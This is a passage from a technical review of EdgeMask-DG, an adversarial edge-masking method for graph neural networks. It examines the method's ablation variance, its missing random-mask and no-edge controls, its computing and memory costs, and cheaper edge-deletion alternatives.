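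A tiny penalty could have a large effect because Adam scales each weight's steps by the typical size of its gradient. If the classification loss barely responded to the mask, even a very weak penalty could control how the mask network's weights move. But a penalty of 0.0001 should then have helped about as much as one of 0.00001.

It seems more likely that results vary more than the reported standard deviations suggest. Those are about 0.3 points for single runs, so averages of five runs should have a standard deviation of about 0.14, but the six averages in the table have a standard deviation of 0.48. If $\lambda$ made no difference, single runs would have to vary by about 1.1 points to produce that spread. However, the default setting, $\lambda = 0.001$, scored 71.59 here and 71.62 in the main results, which suggests less variation. That agreement would be weaker evidence if both sets of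 runs used the same seeds.

The $\lambda = 0$ row also tests the adversary without the penalty, because the mask network is still trained to raise the loss. This setting scored 70.60 per cent, only 0.1 points more than the enriched graph with no mask, which scored 70.5. On the same collection, the ablation gives the mask a gain of 1.1 points, its largest on an enriched graph. Either nearly all of that gain depends on the penalty, or a good part of it is chance.

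### Repeated runs and extra neighbours

Two further sweeps varied the number of nearest neighbours and the number of clusters, with one run per setting. Both included the default setting, but their scores for it differ by 1.56 points, nearly twice the 0.87 points that the mask adds on average on the enriched citation graphs. The lower score, 73.07 per cent, is also below the 73.6 per cent that the enriched graph reached without a mask. Based on the standard deviations in the main results, two such runs should typically differ by only about 0.7 points, so something besides the random seed may have changed between the sweeps.

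The results vary too much for the cluster sweep to show which number of clusters is best. Every number from 100 to 300 gave a micro-F1 between 74.0 and 75.0 per cent. Micro-F1 fell to 71.3 per cent with 50 clusters, but that average appears to leave out at least one collection because the computer ran out of memory.

The number of neighbours had a much larger effect.

| Nearest neighbours per paper | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
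|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.8 | 72.6 |
| 5 | 72.6 | 71.2 |
| 10 | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| 20 | 68.7 | 64.3 |
| 50 | 63.6 | 51.7 |

Macro-F1 fell furthest as the number of neighbours increased, which suggests that the smaller research areas suffered most. Bhattacharya and Manwani reasonably attribute the decline to noise, since a paper's fiftieth most similar paper is less likely to share its research area than the third most similar. But these scores are for the complete method, including the mask. With 20 or more neighbours, EdgeMask-DG* scored below the 70.6 per cent that the original graph averaged in the ablation with neither mask nor added edges.

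This result is evidence against the idea that the mask filters out bad edges. A good filter would have removed most of the unhelpful neighbours, so adding more of them would have done little harm. The result fits better with the threshold rule, under which an effective adversary keeps edges that mislead the classifier.

### Which edges the mask removes

On the citation graphs, the mask removed 68.3 per cent of the added edges and 18.9 per cent of the original ones. Across all the datasets, it removed 61 to 71 per cent of the added edges and 16 to 24 per cent of the original ones. The mask only weakens edges, so "removed" must mean that an edge's value fell below some cut-off, which the paper doesn't give.

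The enriched citation graphs have about 59 added edges for every 100 original ones. Removing 40 of the added edges and 19 of the original ones leaves about 100 edges, so the masked graph is almost the same size as the original graph, but about a fifth of its edges are added ones.

Bhattacharya and Manwani infer that the mask removes edges specific to one domain and that the surviving added edges carry information that holds in every domain. The removal rates don't show this. An adversary also removes edges that help the classifier, so a high removal rate could mean that the added edges were particularly useful. The rate could also be high because the mask network learned to give low values to pairs of similar papers.

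The low removal rate for citations is harder to explain. If most citations help the classifier, an effective adversary should remove most of them, but this one removed only a fifth. The mask may have been far from the worst case, or most citations may mislead the classifier, in which case it might do better without them.

One could directly test whether the mask gives low values to spurious edges by using a graph from an unseen domain, with labels for evaluation. After computing the mask values, one would delete the edges with the lowest values and compare the classifier's accuracy with its accuracy after deleting the same number of edges at random. If the lowest-valued edges are spurious, deleting them should raise accuracy more than deleting random edges.

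### The missing controls

The ablation compares an adversarial mask with no mask. Adding a random mask of equal strength would show whether it matters which edges the adversary weakens. On citation graphs, the adversarial mask would have to improve on a strong control, since random deletion alone raised a GIN's micro-F1 by 7 to 8 points in Chen and colleagues' tests. A random mask may add less to the attention network, whose dropout already deletes some messages at random.

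Shuffling the mask values among all the edges would weaken added and original edges equally, removing about 37 per cent of each on the citation graphs, and so leave a different mix of edges from the adversary's. A second version should therefore shuffle the values separately among the added edges and among the original edges. If that version performed as well as EdgeMask-DG*, the benefit would come from how much of each kind the mask removes, and a fixed rule could replace the mask network.

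Results on one dataset wouldn't show how much the mask contributes on the others. *Effects of Dropout on Performance in Long-range Graph Learning Tasks* (2025) finds that random edge deletion tends to improve predictions that depend on nearby nodes and worsen those that depend on distant ones. On the German Twitch network, which EdgeMask-DG* uses for training, a GCN became less accurate as the deletion rate rose. The adversarial mask might therefore beat a random one easily on Twitch but only narrowly, if at all, on the citation graphs.

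Some evidence suggests that a learned choice of edges can beat a random one. A fuller version of *ADEdgeDrop* repeats its comparison on eight graphs, with 22 to 70 per cent of the edges deleted. On all eight, a GCN trained on the learned graph beat one trained on a randomly thinned graph of the same size, by 0.5 to 4 points. But these tests were again within single graphs. The predictor also favours edges between similar nodes, and an adversarial mask may well remove those edges.

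The same paper shows how removing a component can exaggerate its value. Removing the adversary lowered accuracy from 50.1 to 36.8 per cent on Chameleon, but by only 0.4 to 2.2 points on the seven other graphs. A plain GCN scored 48.2 per cent on Chameleon, so the edge predictor without its adversary was harmful there. The complete method gained 1.9 points over the plain GCN, compared with 13.3 over the version without the adversary.

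The other missing control is a classifier with no edges. The simplest version would train the same attention network, with the same settings, on graphs where each node is connected only to itself. Chen and colleagues came close to this test when they trained a GIN on cluster edges alone, and it did almost as well as their full method. If a network with no edges matched EdgeMask-DG* on the citation collections, the mask might be doing little more than teaching the classifier to ignore each node's neighbours.

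## Costs of edge masking

In the ablation by Bhattacharya and Manwani, the mask added 0.3 to 1.8 points, depending on the test and on whether the graph had extra edges. But the mask requires a second network and more training steps. Preparing the extra edges takes a lot of computation on large graphs, and a network trained on weakened edges may do worse where those edges are useful.

### Computing time

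For a graph with $N$ nodes and $M$ edges, the cost of one training step is proportional to

$$NFP + MP + LMhH$$

The first term comes from compressing each node's $F$ features to $P = 128$ numbers, and the second from giving every edge a mask value. The third comes from sending messages along every edge in each of $L$ layers, with $h$ attention heads that each use $H$ numbers. In a sparse graph, the number of edges grows in proportion to the number of nodes, so doubling the number of nodes roughly doubles the computation.

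Finding nearest neighbours means comparing every pair of nodes, which takes about $N^2$ operations. Spectral clustering calculates the eigenvectors of an $N \times N$ matrix, which takes about $N^3$ operations. The table gives Bhattacharya and Manwani's estimates for 200 epochs on three source graphs of 10,000 nodes each.

| Version | Growth of preparation cost | Operations to prepare | Operations to train |
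|---|---|---|---|
| Mask only | – | 0 | 6 million |
| Mask and nearest-neighbour edges | $N^2$ | 300 million | 6 million |
| Mask, nearest-neighbour and cluster edges | $N^3$ | 3 trillion | 60 billion |

They conclude that preparation is the bottleneck in both versions with added edges. That must be true for large enough graphs, but the example ignores constants that matter at 10,000 nodes. The 6 million operations allow one operation per node in each epoch. By the paper's own constants, each edge takes 4,225 operations per step, and there are 3,600 steps. With 20 edges per node, training would take about 3 trillion operations even without added edges. (The preparation figures leave out constants too, since comparing two abstracts takes thousands of operations.)

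Those constants also assume 7 features per node, while the citation graphs have 6,775. Compressing that many features takes 867,200 multiplications per node. In the example, this comes to 31 trillion over all of training, ten times the estimate for spectral clustering. Software that skips zeros could avoid most of this work, because an abstract contains few of the 6,775 words. Computing the mask once per graph in each epoch, instead of six times, would also reduce the work.

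### Measured times and memory

Bhattacharya and Manwani measured training time on the citation graphs while varying the number of clusters. The middle column shows how many pairs the ACM collection would contain if all clusters were the same size. The method uses a tenth of the pairs as edges.

| Clusters | Pairs in equal clusters | Average training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 870,000 | 393 |
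| 100 | 430,000 | 363 |
| 150 | 290,000 | 324 |
| 200 | 210,000 | 309 |
| 250 | 170,000 | 325 |
| 300 | 140,000 | 319 |

Five or six minutes is acceptable. Going from 100 to 200 clusters halved the number of pairs but cut the time by only 15 per cent, so most of the time probably went on something other than the cluster edges. The mask's share is unknown because the paper gives no time for plain training and doesn't specify whether the reported times include preparing the edges. Each epoch has five task steps and one mask step, which also runs the task network, so the mask adds at least a fifth to the computation of the task steps alone. An epoch takes at least six times as much computation as an epoch of plain training with one step.

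The GPU ran out of memory with 50 clusters, so 393 seconds can't be an average over all three test collections. Clusters of equal size shouldn't have caused this. Each message contains 512 numbers, or about 2 kilobytes, so 87,000 cluster edges would need less than 0.4 gigabytes per layer, counting both directions. But if one cluster contained half of the ACM papers, it would have 11 million pairs, and a tenth of those would need 4.5 gigabytes per layer. The experiments used NVIDIA 2080 cards, which usually have 8 gigabytes in total. Memory use therefore depends heavily on the size of the largest cluster, which is hard to predict for a new graph.

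ArXiv, with 169,343 papers, is a bigger problem. A matrix of the similarities between every pair of papers would have about 29 billion entries and take up 115 gigabytes at four bytes each. The training graph contains only papers from before 2011, so its matrix would be smaller, but even half as many papers would need 29 gigabytes. Bhattacharya and Manwani report results for ArXiv without explaining how they avoided this. They may have stored only the largest similarities or used an approximate clustering method. Elliptic is easier despite its 203,769 transactions, because they are divided among dozens of separate graphs.

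The mask network scales well because it uses only an edge's two endpoints. *ADEdgeDrop* instead scores edges on a line graph, where a node with $d$ neighbours produces about $d^2/2$ connections. *Not All Neighbors Matter* (Song, Duvignau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most connected paper in ArXiv has 13,161 links. That paper would add about 87 million connections to the line graph, compared with 1.2 million edges in all of ArXiv.

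### Accuracy on the training domains

A classifier trained under adversarial masks might gain accuracy on new graphs but lose it on graphs like those it trained on, which matters if it must handle both. Comparing accuracy on held-out nodes from the source graphs, with and without the mask, would show whether this happens, but Bhattacharya and Manwani report accuracy only on unseen domains.

In theory, edge masking could reduce performance a lot. Deleting edges can make a training label wrong when the label depends on how the nodes are connected. The weak result on Facebook-100 doesn't show how large the loss is, because it was also measured on universities not seen in training.

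Deleting edges during training can also help within a single graph. *ADEdgeDrop*, a related method, improved on plain training in all 18 combinations of three networks and six graphs, by 0.9 to 10 points. These tests used only 20 labelled nodes per class, so the networks could easily overfit, and any disturbance might have helped. Unlike *ADEdgeDrop*, EdgeMask-DG also targets the edges that help the classifier most.

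Song and colleagues tested four simple methods of deleting edges before training. Rank Degree selects a quarter of the nodes, mostly well-connected ones, and leaves the rest with no edges. With this method, accuracy fell by 11 to 28 points on the three largest graphs. The other three methods mostly kept accuracy close to the original, and two of them guarantee that every connected node keeps at least one edge. An adversarial mask has no such guarantee, so it could weaken all of a node's edges at once.

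### Information from distant nodes

Deletion also makes it harder for information to cross several edges. Singh, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Random Edge-Dropping on Over-Squashing in Graph Neural Networks*, calculated this for a linear network that averages each node's features with its neighbours'. If each edge disappears with probability $q$, a node with $d$ neighbours gives its own features an expected weight of

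$$\frac{1-q^{d+1}}{(1-q)(d+1)}$$

and its neighbours share the rest equally. With three neighbours and no deletion, the node and each neighbour have a weight of 0.25. With $q = 0.5$, the node's own weight rises to 0.47 and each neighbour's falls to 0.18. If every node has three neighbours, the influence of a node two steps away in a two-layer network falls by half, and that of a node six steps away in a six-layer network falls to about an eighth. Singh and colleagues prove that in a linear network with $L$ layers, the influence of nodes exactly $L$ steps away always falls as the deletion rate rises.

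They then trained networks with two to eight layers at deletion rates from 0 to 0.9, and restored all edges for testing. The table gives the rank correlation between deletion rate and test accuracy. A positive value means accuracy tended to rise with more deletion.

| | Cora | CiteSeer | Chameleon | Squirrel | German Twitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homophily score | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
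| GCN | +0.40 | +0.45 | −0.72 | −0.61 | −0.51 |
| Attention network | +0.55 | +0.55 | −0.24 | −0.64 | −0.39 |

Test accuracy tended to rise on the two graphs with high homophily and fall on the other three. On those three, the GCN's accuracy on the training nodes rose as more edges were deleted, so it wasn't simply failing to learn. Singh and colleagues conclude that it overfitted to patterns among nearby nodes. But they assume that low homophily means a task depends on distant nodes. Neighbours from other classes can also be informative, so deleting edges may have lowered accuracy by removing useful information from nearby nodes.

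The mask in EdgeMask-DG could weaken information from distant nodes more than random edge deletion does. When random deletion removes an edge from an averaging network, the weights on the remaining edges grow to compensate, but the mask only shrinks messages. The enriched graph partly offsets this, because two similar papers that were far apart in the citation graph may become neighbours. A two-layer task network can't use information from more than two steps away, so this loss would mainly affect deeper networks.

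The German Twitch result also suggests a reason to report accuracy on the source graph. Randomly deleting edges tended to lower accuracy within that network, while the adversarial mask, trained on the same network, raised the average score on other Twitch networks by 1.8 points in the ablation without added edges. The results come from different methods, but they are consistent with a classifier that becomes less accurate on the German network and more accurate on the others.

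### Tuning and unstable training

EdgeMask-DG* has at least five settings of its own: the penalty weight, the numbers of neighbours and clusters, and the share of each kind of added edge to use. Bhattacharya and Manwani tried six penalty weights, five numbers of neighbours and six numbers of clusters, but changed only one setting at a time. Trying all 180 combinations for a single choice of unseen collection would take about 18 hours at 363 seconds per run, or nearly four days with five runs each.

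Without target labels, it's also hard to know which run is best. Training on one source collection and validating on the other, then swapping them, would double the number of runs. Validating on held-out source papers takes fewer runs, but if masking lowers accuracy on those papers, this method would favour a mask that does very little. A poor choice can reduce accuracy substantially, as happened with 50 nearest neighbours.

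*ADEdgeDrop* also needs tuning. Its search ranges allow 600 combinations of three settings, and the best threshold for deleting edges differed between graphs. Random deletion needs only a deletion rate. Song and colleagues found that no setting for their simpler methods was best everywhere, but accuracy varied little outside extreme values.

Training two networks against each other may also fail to converge. Suppose a paper has two equally useful edges, A and B. If the classifier relies more on A, the adversary weakens A. The classifier then shifts to B, and the adversary weakens B instead. In a simple model, the loss is $xy$, where $x$ is how much more the classifier relies on A than on B, and $y$ is how much more the adversary weakens A than B. The solution is $x = y = 0$, but if the networks take small alternating steps, $x$ and $y$ circle this point without reaching it. Real losses are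 more complicated, and weight decay may damp the cycle.

An adversarial edge mask makes it harder to decide when to stop training, because a rising training loss can mean either that the classifier has got worse or that the mask has become more harmful. In *ADEdgeDrop*, the training losses fell overall but fluctuated as the graph changed, and validation accuracy also fluctuated. Bhattacharya and Manwani show no loss curves and train for a fixed 200 epochs on the citation graphs.

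The ablation gives some indirect evidence that combining the mask with added edges may make results less stable than using either alone. On the original graphs, results varied slightly less between runs with the mask than without it in all nine rows. On the enriched graphs, they varied more with the mask in seven of nine rows. For example, the standard deviation rose from 0.6 to 1.4 points on DBLPv7 and from 1.0 to 1.7 on Twitch. Each standard deviation comes from only five runs, so it is a rough estimate of the spread.

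### Cheaper ways to change the graph

Randomly deleting edges during training needs one random number per edge and no second network, and it helped a good deal in Chen and colleagues' citation tests. A fair comparison with the adversarial mask should give both methods the same computing time. In the time needed to train EdgeMask-DG*, one could probably train several networks with random deletion and average their predictions.

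Permanently deleting edges can save time and memory. EdgeMask-DG* can't make these savings because its mask values never reach exactly 0, so the network still has to process every edge, including the added ones. Song and colleagues tested a method called K-Neighbor, which picks up to five random edges at each node and keeps an edge if either end picks it. On a network of 2.4 million Amazon products, it removed 83 per cent of the edges and lowered a GCN's accuracy by 0.2 points. A graph attention network trained on the full graph took 413 seconds to make its predictions on that graph and 35 seconds on the reduced one, with a 0.7 per cent drop in accuracy.

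Training on fewer edges isn't always faster. Random deletion slowed the GCN on most of the graphs, and the savings on small graphs were minimal. In 11 of 20 cases, K-Neighbor saved enough time in a single training run to make up for its preparation time. Das, Navuluru and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaffold* that choosing edges more carefully matches or comes close to full-graph accuracy with less than half the memory, using 10 to 50 per cent of the edges in each reduced graph. Their method chooses edges by how well the remaining paths can replace the deleted edges, and it doesn't use labels.

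Evening out the degrees is another option that needs no adversary. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues add edges to poorly connected nodes, which works well for small molecules but requires a very large number of edges when a graph has large hubs. Giving every paper in ArXiv as many links as the most connected one would take about 1.1 billion edges, nearly a thousand times the present number. K-Neighbor avoids this growth by removing edges from well-connected nodes instead. It can't even out a star, because each leaf keeps its only edge and the hub therefore keeps them all.

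Song and colleagues trained and tested within the same graph, so their results are evidence about speed and accuracy in that setting, not about accuracy on new domains. Testing K-Neighbor on the unseen citation collections would be an easy way to find out whether more even node degrees also help on new domains.
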